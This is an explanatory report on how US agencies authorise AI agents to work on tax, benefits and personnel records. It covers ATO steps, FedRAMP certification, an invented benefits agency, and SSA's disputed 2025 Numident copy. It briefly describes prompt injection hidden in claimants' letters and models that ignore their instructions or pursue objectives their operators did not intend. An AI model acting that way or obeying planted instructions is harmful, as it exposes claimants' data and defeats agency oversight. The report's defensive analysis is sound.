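# Checks before AI agents are given access to sensitive government records

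## AI agents and state records: the decision to be made

Governments hold records on nearly everyone they govern, including their income, benefits, government salaries and the findings of security investigators. Several governments are now building or buying AI agents that could work on those records. In an AI agent, an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human involvement. Before giving an agent access to a state database, officials normally check its security, compliance with privacy law, permissions and performance. Someone then has to decide what the agent may see and change.

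The US standards agency NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools and lets it take actions at its own discretion. NIST limited its questions to systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves. That includes a system that files a change of address, but not a chatbot that only explains pension rules. In *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, divides an agent's work into collecting data, evaluating it and acting on it. GAO also notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent, so different adoption figures may count different kinds of systems. Since 29 September 2026, US agencies have written "super intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write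 "AI", as on the page *Super intelligence at Social Security*.

### What there is to protect

Tax databases hold income, employers, bank details and family circumstances. Benefits databases hold much of the same information, often with medical evidence, and their entries trigger monthly payments. Personnel files cover the pay, performance and discipline of public employees. Security databases contain background investigations, watch lists and sometimes the names of people a leak would endanger. Criminals want this material, and fraudsters make roughly 1 billion attempts a month to get information out of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, according to an official quoted in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026).

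Security specialists aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of records. Confidentiality means that only people with a right to see a record can see it. Integrity means that the record is correct and nobody has altered it without authority. Availability means that staff and the public can use the record when they need it. Failures differ in how soon people notice them and whether the harm can be undone. An agency cannot take back a leaked medical file. It can correct a wrong entry, but only once someone notices, and until then it pays the wrong amount and other offices treat the entry as true. People notice an outage within minutes, but a claimant whose payment arrives a week late may already have missed the rent.

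Permission to see records (read access) mainly threatens confidentiality, while permission to create, change or delete them (write access) threatens integrity and availability. An agent with only read access may still damage integrity indirectly, if it writes a bad summary and an employee who trusts it makes the wrong entry. The harm does not require an attacker. NIST lists separately the risk that a model nobody has tampered with may threaten all three properties, for instance by pursuing an objective its operators did not intend.

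### An invented agency

The checks are easier to follow with an example, such as an invented benefits agency with 4 million claimants. It receives 400,000 reports of changed circumstances a year (about 1,600 every working day), such as a new job, a partner moving in or a child leaving home. At present a caseworker opens each report, reads the file, looks up the claimant's income and adjusts the payment.

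The agency wants an agent to do this work. The agent would read the claimant's message and case file, check the stated income against tax data, and then either propose a change to the payment or make it. If 1% of the changes were wrong (an illustrative figure), 4,000 payments a year would be wrong.

The closest real counterpart is an IRS pilot. After other software flags a suspicious tax return, the IRS wants an agent to read the taxpayer's reply, summarise it, build a case and pass the case to an employee, who decides. The official Bracken interviewed called this "clerical, rote work".

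### Five kinds of access

"Access to the benefits system" could mean at least five different permissions, and the invented agency would have to settle each one.

The narrowest form of access is reading one record. To handle one report, the agent needs only one claimant's file, so a failure exposes only one claimant. The claimant's message deserves some suspicion because an outsider wrote it and could have hidden instructions to the model in it, a technique known as prompt injection. But if the agent can open only the sender's file, a successful attack reveals little that the sender did not already know.

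Searching across records removes that limit. A year's reports concern at most 400,000 people, a tenth of the claimants, but an agent with a general search permission can reach all 4 million. A single error or attack can then disclose records in bulk. Search also lets the agent pick out people by a trait, including claimants who never contacted the agency. Handling one claimant's report doesn't require this kind of search, though some legitimate work does. For example, the Australian Taxation Office uses AI to scan every account on myID, the digital identity platform it manages, and score the risk of identity theft. Staff then decide whether to suspend an account. Cyber security agencies in the US and allied countries advised in May 2026 against giving agents broad access to sensitive data, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026).

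The income check requires combining tax and benefits databases. People gave their figures to the tax authority for tax purposes, and linking them to a benefits file can reveal things that neither database shows alone. Combining the data also creates new errors. A yearly tax figure is a poor guide to earnings in a particular month, so a careless comparison can make an honest claimant look like a fraud. US law restricts such sharing between agencies, and the IRS official in Bracken's report would like those restrictions loosened.

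When the agent drafts a change, the payment stays the same until a caseworker approves the draft. The risk is then in the approval, because a caseworker who sees only the agent's summary may approve a mistake that the full file would have exposed. With 1,600 drafts a day, caseworkers are under pressure to read only the summary.

Letting the agent change records itself removes that stop. If the agent misreads one common type of payslip, it can alter every similar case before the first complaint arrives. Write access can mean correcting a phone number, creating a new case, changing a payment or deleting a file, so the scope of the permission matters a great deal. A plan from GSA, the US government's procurement and property agency, includes the broader task of "detection and correction of errors in large administrative datasets". If such corrections took effect without review, the model would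 have write access to an entire dataset.

These permissions have no simple order of risk. An agent that can search 4 million medical files but change nothing is probably more dangerous than one that can update a single claimant's phone number.

### How far governments have gone

The fullest public record is the US inventory of AI uses. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list most of their uses, whether in development, on trial, in operation or retired. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

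Federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports growth of 69%, across 41 agencies. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 105%, across 56 agencies. Both give the same 2025 total, but their baselines differ. Government Executive starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, whereas growth of 69% implies about 2,140. Some of the growth is due to reporting rules rather than new uses. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman attributed the jump to those rules in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

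Many of the 3,611 AI uses are not in full operation. Brookings found that nearly 60% of those with a known stage were still in pilot or pre-deployment. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which draws on the government's own file, counts 1,479 uses in pre-deployment, 440 in pilot, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired, leaving 338 with no stage. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 deployed or piloted, 338 more than AI Analytics does. That difference matches the number of uses with no stage, so one of the two counts has probably mishandled a label.

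The inventory is a weak guide to what agents can access or change. Its fields cover personal information and security authorisation, but none shows whether a system can change a record. Agencies also write their own entries, and counts of AI uses vary. The Treasury listed 61 uses at the IRS for 2025, while GAO found 126 active there that summer, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies*. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) covers a September 2026 report that put the number in the hundreds and found that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some.

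Agents make up a small part of this. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* describes two agentic tools in the Treasury's inventory, both at the IRS and in pre-deployment. One checks cloud infrastructure code and has no evident need for taxpayer records. The other would read scanned mail from taxpayers and decide where to route it. FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'* describes a research tool on trial at the health department, plus planned agents for freedom of information requests and for staff questions about ethics rules. By contrast, FedTech's *How Agentic AI in Government Can Transform Federal Operations* (2026) repeats a figure that 82% of government organisations have deployed agents. That figure comes from research done for Salesforce, which sells agents, and the federal inventories don't support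 it.

The largest named deployment is at the Pentagon, outside the inventory. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that staff there used a Google tool to build more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks. The agents ran 1.1 million sessions by mid-April, about 11 each, so many were probably experiments. These agents do read sensitive material. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* suggests using them to turn images of controlled unclassified information, a category that can include personal data, into memos. The announcement describes reading files and producing documents, and does not mention changing entries in pay or personnel systems. An official said in Bloomberg Law's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that classified networks are to follow.

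Civilian agencies that hold records on the public have mostly got as far as pilots and plans:

- The IRS fraud agent would read taxpayers' letters and draft cases, with no write access to the outcome. It is a pilot with no deployment date, and Bracken's report leaves open whether it has yet handled live taxpayer files.
- The Labor Department announced in March 2026 that an agent would take callers' details and open formal cases. That is write access, though for creating records and not for altering a payment. FedTech describes it as a plan.
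- The Veterans Health Administration has deployed an "agentic operation system" to more than 150 medical centres and clinics. The account in FedTech leans on a Salesforce executive and does not establish whether the system reads or changes patient records.
- The Social Security Administration, which serves 70 million people, asked outsiders for ideas on AI and agents in August 2026. The *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) is for planning only. Its chief AI officer had said in June that agents were ready for mission use, but the tool that he described as in daily use, according to MeriTalk, searches policy documents and not claimants' files.

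Most AI systems with confirmed access to personal claims are of an older kind than agents. FedTech reports that the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, uses about 250 models a day to check 4 to 5 million claims. The models flag suspicious billing, and human investigators take up the riskiest cases. New Zealand's 2026 survey of government AI ranks agentic AI third among the technologies in use, according to Digital.govt.nz, but the ranking does not show which records those systems can access. Neither source confirms that any agent changes benefit payments or tax records on its own. Most agencies therefore still have to decide whether to give agents write access.

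### The order of the checks

The sequence varies between agencies, and some checks run side by side. For the invented agency, under US practice, it would look roughly like this:

| Check | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Need and risk class | Programme head and Chief AI Officer | Whether an agent suits the task, and whether the use counts as high-impact |
| Law and privacy | Lawyers and privacy officials, at the tax agency too | Whether the agent may use tax data for this purpose, and which data |
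| Cloud approval | FedRAMP, the programme that assesses cloud services once for many agencies | Whether the hosting service meets federal security requirements |
| Permissions | Owners of the system and of each database | Which records the agent can read and which it can change |
| Testing | Programme staff and security testers | Whether the agent makes few enough errors and resists manipulation |
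| Authority to operate | The authorising official, a senior executive who answers for the risk | Whether to run the system and accept the remaining risk |
| Staged release | Programme managers | Which changes need a caseworker's approval, and when to relax that |

The first row has more influence than it seems to. High-impact uses must meet minimum risk practices such as testing before deployment, and a use counts as high-impact only if the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision. An agency could argue that an agent that only drafts changes falls outside that definition. Brookings traced 32 uses that lost their high-risk label between 2024 and 2025, and for more than half of them the agency gave this reason. The Chief AI Officer can also waive individual practices, but must justify the waiver in writing and report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days. At GSA,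 the same officer chairs the AI governance board and the AI safety team.

Outsiders can seldom confirm that an agency carried out the checks. Brookings found that agencies had left out some of the required information about risk measures for more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses in operation in 2025. An agency may have performed a check without reporting it, but a claimant can't tell that from a blank field.

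Evaluations of the model itself have no separate row. These include alignment evaluations, which test whether a model tends to act against the intentions of its developers, operators or users. The Office of Management and Budget's inventory has fields for testing, impact assessment and independent review of each use, but no field for the results of model evaluations.

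## Authority to operate: how an agency accepts a system's risk

Before a US agency runs a new system, its authorising official must accept the remaining risk by signing an authority to operate (ATO). The official signs near the end of the checks, but preparation starts while the system is still being planned.

The duty comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its records in proportion to the harm that a leak, alteration or loss could cause. Every year, the agency's inspector general or an outside auditor must evaluate whether its security programme works. NIST's Risk Management Framework sets out the detailed method. The commissioner of the Social Security Administration (SSA), Bisignano (2025), told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency applies the framework to all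 its systems.

### The seven steps

1. Prepare: the agency appoints a system owner and an authorising official. It also draws the system boundary, the line around the hardware, software and data that the authorisation will cover.
2. Categorise: staff judge how much harm would follow if the system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. Limited harm means a low rating, serious harm means moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm means high. The system as a whole takes the highest of the three ratings.
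3. Select: the rating determines a starting set of controls, which are specified security or privacy safeguards. They come from SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue of more than 1,000 entries. The starting set has about 150 for a low system, 290 for a moderate one and 370 for a high one. Staff then add or drop controls to suit the system and record their reasons.
4. Implement: the team puts the controls in place and describes them in a security plan.
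5. Assess: an assessor reads the documents, interviews staff, tests the system and marks each control as satisfied or not. For moderate and high systems, the assessor must be independent of the team.
6. Authorise: the authorising official reads the plan, the assessor's report and a list of unfixed weaknesses, then approves the system, approves it with conditions or refuses.
7. Monitor: staff track changes, retest controls and report new risks to the authorising official.

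The list of unfixed weaknesses, officially a "plan of action and milestones", gives each weakness an owner and a deadline. A system can go live with entries still open. An ATO therefore records that a named official reviewed the known risks and judged them acceptable for the agency, and doesn't certify that the system is secure.

### Rating the benefits agent

The invented benefits agency has to rate its agent before it can choose any controls. The result depends heavily on the access that it has in mind:

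| | Opens one file at a time and drafts changes | Searches all files and changes payments |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Moderate: a leak exposes one claimant's medical and bank details | High: a leak could expose 4 million claimants |
| Integrity | Moderate: a wrong draft that a caseworker misses could cost someone the rent | High: one repeated mistake could alter thousands of payments |
| Availability | Low: caseworkers take the reports back | Moderate: the agency may no longer have enough caseworkers to do so |
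| System rating | Moderate | High |

These are judgements, and another agency could defend different ones. The lower rating holds only if software outside the model enforces the limit of one file at a time. Instructing the model to stay within the limit would not be enough, because it might not follow the instruction.

The rating measures how severe the harm could be, but not how likely it is. If two agents have the same access, one that makes a mistake in one of every 100 cases gets the same rating as one that makes a mistake in one of every 10,000. The rating therefore depends heavily on the access the agency grants and hardly at all on the model it chooses. The agency considers likelihood later, when the assessor reports and the official weighs the remaining risk.

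Suppose the agency chooses the drafting agent and a moderate rating. The assessor signs in with the agent's account and tries to open a stranger's file, which the system should block. She then finds that the logs record each draft but omit the tax figures behind it. If a claimant appealed, nobody could reconstruct why the payment changed. The team promises a fix within 90 days and adds the weakness to the list. The authorising official could refuse to sign until the logs include those figures, or sign on condition that the agent handles only 100 reports a day until then.

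### Where the process strains

An agency can encrypt data, limit an account's permissions and cut the account off for an agent just as it can for other software. The first difficulty is the system boundary. The agent's tools and the case files are inside it, but the model usually runs outside it, on a cloud company's computers. Every time the agent handles a report, parts of a claimant's file go out to the model and a proposed action comes back.

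NIST's framework lets an agency rely on an outside supplier's controls, usually with evidence from FedRAMP, but the agency remains responsible for the risk. The FedRAMP evidence covers the service that hosts the model, while the agency's own assessor examines the software around it. Neither assessment obviously covers how the model reacts to a confusing letter about a lost job, so the authorising official would have to ask for evidence of that specifically.

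Many controls also assume that the user is a person. SSA's safeguards, described in a later letter (Bisignano, 2026), include suitability checks on staff, yearly training and signed acknowledgements of data policies. An agent has no employment history to check and no job to lose. SSA also monitors user behaviour and watches for large attachments and uploads. Opening 1,600 files in a day would be alarming from a caseworker but normal for the benefits agent. Staff would need to set separate alarm thresholds for the agent before they had much experience of its normal behaviour.

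Other controls rely on software having predictable inputs. SP 800-53, for example, includes a control for checking that an input's format, length or range is acceptable, so that a date field rejects 32 May. But a claimant's letter can contain almost any text, and a hidden instruction to the model may be written in good English and pass every such check.

An agent may also behave differently when it handles the same case twice. Ordinary software that blocks a forbidden request once will normally block it again, but one pass is much weaker evidence that an agent will. Suppose an agent mishandles one report in 1,000. An assessor who tries 100 reports has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and would need to try about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In operation, at 1,600 reports a day, the same agent would fail once or twice every working day. Marking a control "satisfied"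 hides this difference between agents and ordinary software unless the assessor also reports how many trials she ran.

### When a new model reopens the decision

An authorisation covers a particular system, so a significant change to that system should send it back to the authorising official. NIST defines a significant change as one likely to have a real effect on the system's security or privacy. Its examples include a new or upgraded application and a new type of information, but these count only if they meet that definition, so somebody has to judge each case.

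A new model version resembles an application upgrade, but a supplier can install it without changing the agency's connection, code, accounts or network diagrams. A system owner could therefore log it in good faith as routine maintenance. The new version might read payslips better than the old one and still be easier to trick, and nobody would know without testing it.

Under a workable rule, the invented agency's contract would bar the supplier from changing versions without notice. Staff would keep a set of past cases, including some hostile letters, and run every new version on it. If the results fell outside limits the authorising official had set in advance, the agency would reopen the decision. It should also do so for any new tool or database, whatever the test results, because wider access can change the rating.

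A full reauthorisation for every model version would be slow. Many agencies have traditionally authorised systems for three years at a time, while AI companies may release several model versions in a year. The usual proposal for keeping up with these releases is continuous authorisation, which NIST calls ongoing authorisation. The authorising official still makes a first decision on the whole system, but the authorisation then has no fixed expiry date. The official receives regular monitoring results and reconsiders the decision when the results cross a threshold or something important changes.

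For the benefits agent, those results could include the share of drafts that caseworkers reject, attempts to open forbidden files, and errors found when staff recheck a random sample. The sample matters most, because the rejection rate is also low when caseworkers approve everything. Continuous authorisation also fails if nobody has the authority to stop the agent when the results are bad.

Ongoing authorisation needs a monitoring programme that already works, which is hard to achieve. Ernst & Young's 2025 audit of SSA's security found that the agency had not fully carried out its plan to move to ongoing authorisation, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration’s Information Security Program and Practices* (2025). For some systems, SSA had not completed its monitoring or its ordinary authorisation work. An agency in that position can't safely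 replace periodic reviews with monitoring data it doesn't yet collect.

### NIST's missing overlays for agents

NIST plans to adapt its catalogue to AI through control overlays. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a ready-made selection of controls for one kind of system, with guidance on applying them. An overlay for agents could specify, for example, what the logs must contain or how often to retest after a model update. Each agency currently has to decide these details for itself.

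The project became public in August 2025 with a concept paper, under the name COSAiS. NIST renamed it COSIS on 20 October 2026, when it adopted the government's new wording for AI. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. At the start of December 2026, the page had no draft overlay for single agents or groups of agents.

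The overlay for predictive AI, which would cover tools such as software that scores claims for fraud, is the furthest along. But NIST (2026) has issued only an annotated outline of it, prepared for a workshop that January. NIST recognises that agents differ from such tools, and describes multi-agent systems as several agents making decisions and acting together with limited human supervision. An official who has to authorise a benefits agent today still has no agent overlay to work from, so two agencies could assess the same product against different controls while both following the framework.

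### The Social Security database copied in 2025

Better controls would not fix a poor decision at the sixth step, authorization. In 2025, officials at the Social Security Administration (SSA) approved a copy of one of the government's most sensitive databases against the written advice of security staff. The case did not involve an AI agent, but an agency would approve one with the same kind of sign-off.

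The database, Numident, holds what people enter when they apply for a Social Security card, including their name, date and place of birth, citizenship, address and parents' Social Security numbers. SSA has issued more than 450 million Social Security numbers. The people who wanted the copy came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025 and Elon Musk first led.

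Most of the detail comes from the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025). Borges, who was SSA's chief data officer, did not take part in the decisions and learned of the events from colleagues and internal documents. NPR (2025) separately saw the two most important documents, the risk form and the final authorisation.

On 10 June 2025, John Solly, whom the disclosure describes as a DOGE-aligned hire, asked for a cloud environment that could hold Numident data. The stated purpose was to improve how SSA exchanges data, and Borges did not think such a project would be dangerous with proper controls. By the next day, the request had grown to full administrative access.

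A career official then sent a risk acceptance form to Aram Moghaddassi, SSA's chief information officer, who had come from DOGE. The disclosure puts this on 12 June, while NPR dates the form to 16 June. It set out four problems:

- The environment had no authority to operate.
- Its developers could import other live SSA data as well as Numident.
- They could open the environment to the public.
- They could switch on cloud services that the government had not approved.

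According to the form, unauthorised access to Numident would have a "catastrophic impact to SSA beneficiaries and SSA programs". Security staff recommended using no live data, working with the division that normally ran SSA's cloud, and obtaining an authority to operate (ATO).

The form gave the project a risk score of 15, in the "very high" band. In September 2025 the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee reported that an internal SSA assessment put the likelihood of a catastrophic breach at 35 to 65%. That may be a preset range on the form rather than a forecast for this project. Multiplying a likelihood of 3 out of 5 by an impact of 5 would give a score of 15, and 35 to 65% looks like the middle of a five-step scale. The warning was serious either way, but the percentage probably deserves less weight than the four problems.

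On 23 June, SSA staff approved administrative access to the environment but withheld the data until they understood how to monitor it. Two days later, officials asked Michael Russo, a former chief information officer with links to DOGE, to decide on the transfer and told him it involved live data. He approved it. The copying appears to have happened in late June, according to NPR.

Moghaddassi signed a provisional authorisation on 15 July. He wrote that "the business need is higher than the security risk" and that he accepted all the risks of setting up and running the system.

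The chief information officer signed off the request, as SSA policy required for one this risky, but the sign-off was much weaker as risk management. In the passage quoted in the disclosure, the officer accepts every risk at once, without identifying which of the four problems remained or explaining why the project needed live data. The sign-off also came 20 days after Russo had approved the transfer, whereas Bisignano's 2026 letter describes a process in which SSA assesses controls and identifies gaps before using any information.

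The risk acceptance may also not have been independent. In August an employee in the chief information officer's organisation told Borges that Moghaddassi owned two cloud accounts that the usual division did not manage. The accounts were self-administered and gave access to live data. If the employee was right, the person who accepted the risk also owned the accounts involved.

SSA rejects this account. In September 2025 Bisignano wrote that the agency's acting security chief had investigated the allegation of an unsecured cloud environment and found it "unfounded". He wrote that the data sat on a secured, continuously monitored server where SSA had long kept it, and that the agency had followed its standard process. He also denied that SSA had a "private cloud" or had moved Numident to one.

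Both sides place the data inside SSA's part of Amazon's cloud service. The risk form referred to a "virtual private cloud", Amazon's name for an isolated network within a customer's account, so the denial may partly reflect a difference in terminology. The two sides disagree mainly about who oversaw the system. SSA told NPR that senior career officials had administrative access and that its security team oversaw the system. Borges had heard that nobody outside the former DOGE group could see what code was running on the data. In his reply, Bisignano mentioned neither the risk form nor the July authorisation, even though the committee had asked how SSA assessed the risk.

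### What later reviews found

Two weeks after that reply, the inspector general published Ernst & Young's audit, which rated SSA's overall security programme "Not Effective". The programme fell short in five of six areas and averaged 2.58 on the core measures, on a five-point scale where 4 counts as effective. The auditors recommended a standard process for accepting and monitoring risks. The published summary doesn't mention the Numident copy, so it can't settle that dispute, but it makes "we followed our standard process" a much less reassuring answer. In February 2026 Bisignano wrote that the agency was on track to reach level 4.

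Some of SSA's other assurances about DOGE have proved inaccurate. In January 2026 the government corrected its evidence in a lawsuit over DOGE's access to SSA data. Democracy Forward (2026), a legal group acting for the plaintiffs, told the appeals court that the corrections revealed "material misstatements". Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026) reports that in March 2025, before the Numident copy, DOGE staff shared data through an unapproved outside server, and that SSA could not determine what the data was or whether it still existed. This separate episode shows that SSA's leaders had not known everything that was happening to their data, though it doesn't prove anything about the cloud copy.

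Nobody has published evidence that an outsider obtained the copied database, and SSA says its monitoring has found no unauthorised access. That is less reassuring if the monitoring did not cover the disputed environment. Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the homeland security committee, asked SSA's inspector general in February to investigate DOGE's activities at the agency, but no report on the copy appears to have followed. Bisignano had promised "a total review" of SSA's databases at his confirmation hearing in March 2025 (Bracken, 2026, *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’*). In July 2026 Whitehouse and Wyden (2026), two Democratic senators, complained that SSA had answered their request for an update with assurances but no audit findings.

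GAO's *DOGE* (2026) examined six agencies besides SSA and concluded that Congress and the public lack assurance that those agencies' systems and data were protected.

An official under pressure to launch a benefits agent could easily write what Moghaddassi wrote. A more useful acceptance would list each open weakness, give the reason for tolerating it and set an end date for the permission. Someone with no stake in the launch should sign it.

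### Australia and the UK

Australia's process is similar to the American one. The Information Security Manual, published by the Australian Signals Directorate, sets out six steps, from defining a system to monitoring it. An authorising officer must accept the security risks before the system operates. For systems classified up to SECRET, that officer is normally the agency's chief information security officer or a delegate, and for TOP SECRET systems it is the head of the Signals Directorate or a delegate. At SSA the decision fell to the chief information officer, whose job includes delivering technology projects. A chief information security officer has less reason to favour a launch, but may report to someone who strongly wants it to go ahead.

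UK government departments used to seek a single sign-off for each system through formal accreditation. Under the current approach, Secure by Design, each project names a senior risk owner who answers for security throughout the system's life. A separate scheme, GovAssure, brings in independent reviewers to check departments' most important systems. The UK approach probably suits an agent whose model changes several times a year better than a three-year authorisation would. But it gives security staff no single point at which a project has to stop until a senior official has accepted the risk in writing.

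## FedRAMP: what approval of a cloud AI service covers

The company that hosts an agent's model usually supplies its security evidence through FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs FedRAMP, which began in 2011. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 as the programme for cloud services that handle unclassified government information.

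A FedRAMP certification means that a cloud service has completed FedRAMP's assessment process. FedRAMP called this an "authorization" until May 2026. It changed the name because, as its *What's Changing in 2026* explains, far too many people mistakenly thought an authorization meant the risk had been accepted on behalf of the whole government.

### What a company submits

Suppose the invented benefits agency wants the drafting agent, which it rated moderate. The company that hosts the model seeks a Class C certification, the level that FedRAMP used to call Moderate. FedRAMP (2026) requires a package with three parts:

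- an overview of the service and what the certification would cover
- a record of how the company meets each requirement, and how the company and its assessor checked
- a real or sample copy of the report that agencies will receive regularly after certification.

The company must have checked the package against the live service within the previous seven days. An independent assessor that FedRAMP recognises must also have finished its assessment within the previous three months. The company hires the assessor and remains responsible for the accuracy of everything in the package. FedRAMP then reviews the package and decides whether to certify the service.

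### Who answers for what in the benefits agent

FedRAMP tells agencies never to issue an authority to operate for the cloud service alone. The agency authorises its own system, which uses the service. According to FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization*, the agency should start by deciding what it needs to protect, and only then compare certified services. Before signing, it must configure the service and test its own setup. For the benefits agent, the work divides roughly like this:

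| Part of the system | The company | The benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Secures the computers and network that run the model | Checks that the certification covers the features it will use |
| Staff | Trains its employees and limits their access | Trains caseworkers and chooses the agent's administrators |
| Data connections | Protects the data that arrives | Decides which parts of the case file and tax record to send, and on what terms the company may keep them |
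| Permissions | Supplies accounts, roles and settings | Decides which files the agent can open and what it can change |
| Logs | Records activity on its service | Records each draft and the tax figures behind it |
| Use | Explains the secure settings | Decides which cases the agent handles and who approves its drafts |

Most of the decisions that could hurt a claimant are in the right-hand column. For example, a certified service will securely process whatever file it receives, even if the agency's software has sent the wrong person's file by mistake.

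The agency also has to check the outside suppliers' products that the service relies on. Since November 2026, FedRAMP's public list of services, the Marketplace, has shown these products for each service and whether FedRAMP has certified them, according to FedRAMP (2026). This matters for AI because the company selling a service may not be the one running the model.

FedRAMP (2026) bars agencies from requiring information beyond the standard package unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP. Agencies may still ask clarifying questions. The rule stops dozens of agencies from each repeating the same assessment, which is the programme's purpose. But the standard package doesn't have to show how the model reacts to a letter with hidden instructions. The authorising official for the benefits agent probably has a demonstrable need for that evidence,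 though the agency's head or a delegate has to agree. If they don't, the agency can run the tests itself.

Model updates raise a similar problem. FedRAMP's *Ongoing Agency Authorization* says that companies should generally be able to change a certified service without advance approval from an agency. That is sensible for security fixes, which shouldn't wait for dozens of agencies to approve them. However, the benefits agency also wants its contract to require notice of new model versions, and FedRAMP might treat that clause as an extra requirement for which the agency would also have to demonstrate a need. The agency should find out whether it would before signing the contract.

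### From documents to automated checks

The older route to certification is called Rev5, after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of controls. A company documents how it meets each control. There are 156 at Low, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*. The company has also normally needed an agency to sponsor it by first completing its own authorisation of the service. At the start of the 2025 financial year, final approval was taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years, according to FedRAMP (2025).

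The new route, FedRAMP 20x, needs no sponsor. It replaces most of the control-by-control account with Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of results the company must achieve. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 of them under ten themes, such as incident response and change management. One, which corresponds to about 50 entries in NIST's catalogue, requires that each user or device "can only access the resources they need".

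The company chooses how to demonstrate each result. For encryption, it might run a program every hour that checks all its storage and records a failure if anything is unencrypted. It supplies its evidence in machine-readable files, so an agency can process it with software instead of searching through a long document.

The classes differ mainly in how much evidence they demand. When FedRAMP extended 20x to Moderate, FedRAMP's *RFC-0014 Phase Two Key Security Indicators* proposed very few new indicators, because the existing ones already covered almost every Moderate control. FedRAMP (2026) sets the number of automated checks:

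| Class | Former label | Automated checks per indicator | 20x route in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready | Optional | Open since 3 August |
| B | Low | At least one, recommended | Open since 31 August |
| C | Moderate | At least two, required | Open since 31 August |
| D | High | At least four, required | Not yet open |

Class A is a temporary entry level, for which a recent commercial security audit can replace FedRAMP's own assessment. Agencies should not authorise a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the company is seeking a higher class. No class replaces the agency's own rating of its system.

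FedRAMP tested 20x in two pilots, starting with Low-impact services in 2025. It announced the first four approvals that July (FedRAMP, 2025), and FedRAMP's *Timeline* lists an initial 12 approvals from 26 submissions by September. The second pilot, for Moderate-impact services, ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP had approved nine of them by 27 April (FedRAMP, 2026). In June, it published the final rules and opened 20x to all cloud companies (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026).

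On 2 November 2026, FedRAMP announced the first full Class C certification under those rules. Fitzgerald (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x*, identifies the service as Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform, from the AI search company Perplexity, and dates the certification to 29 October. Earlier Class C services had come through the second pilot, which had lighter requirements. Fitzgerald's employer, Secureframe, sells compliance software and took part in both pilots.

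FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot Class D in late 2026 and open it in early 2027. Until it opens, if the benefits agency chose the agent it rated high, which searches every file and changes payments, it would have to find a Class D service certified through Rev5. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027, but existing certifications last until at least the end of 2028.

### AI services at the front of the queue

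On 12 August 2025, the council of federal chief information officers urged FedRAMP to give priority to conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers, according to GSA. FedRAMP agreed within a week. To qualify, FedRAMP (2025) required a service to:

- offer business features such as single sign-on and role-based access
- keep customers' data separate, and keep anything a model learned from that data inside the customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise
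- show demand from at least five large agencies, or have the council's recommendation
- be available through GSA's purchasing programme
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

None of these conditions concerns how often the model makes mistakes or how easily someone can trick it. The priority was for chat tools, and one that helps an employee write a memo poses much less risk than an agent working on claimants' files.

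OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the list and aimed to complete a Low authorisation by early November 2025, but it missed that date. In December, FedRAMP (2025) expected all three of the AI services then on the list to reach Low in January. Perplexity, which GSA (2025) had named as one of the first two, reached Low on 1 February 2026, according to its FedRAMP Marketplace entry, *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*. So until Perplexity received its Class C certification in October, an agency using it to build a moderate-rated agent would have had evidence only at the Low level. An official considering ChatGPT should check its current entry, because a service can be on the list without being certified.

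Other AI companies have not waited for 20x. In June 2026, Sierra, which sells an AI customer service platform, announced a High certification in partnership with the cloud company Knox Systems. Sierra must have used the older route, because 20x had no equivalent level. Under FedRAMP's rules, each agency decides whether a service is ready for it to deploy, although Sierra's *Certification Equips U.S. Government Agencies to Transform Customer Experience* (2026) claims that the platform "is ready for government deployment".

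### Is automated evidence stronger than paperwork?

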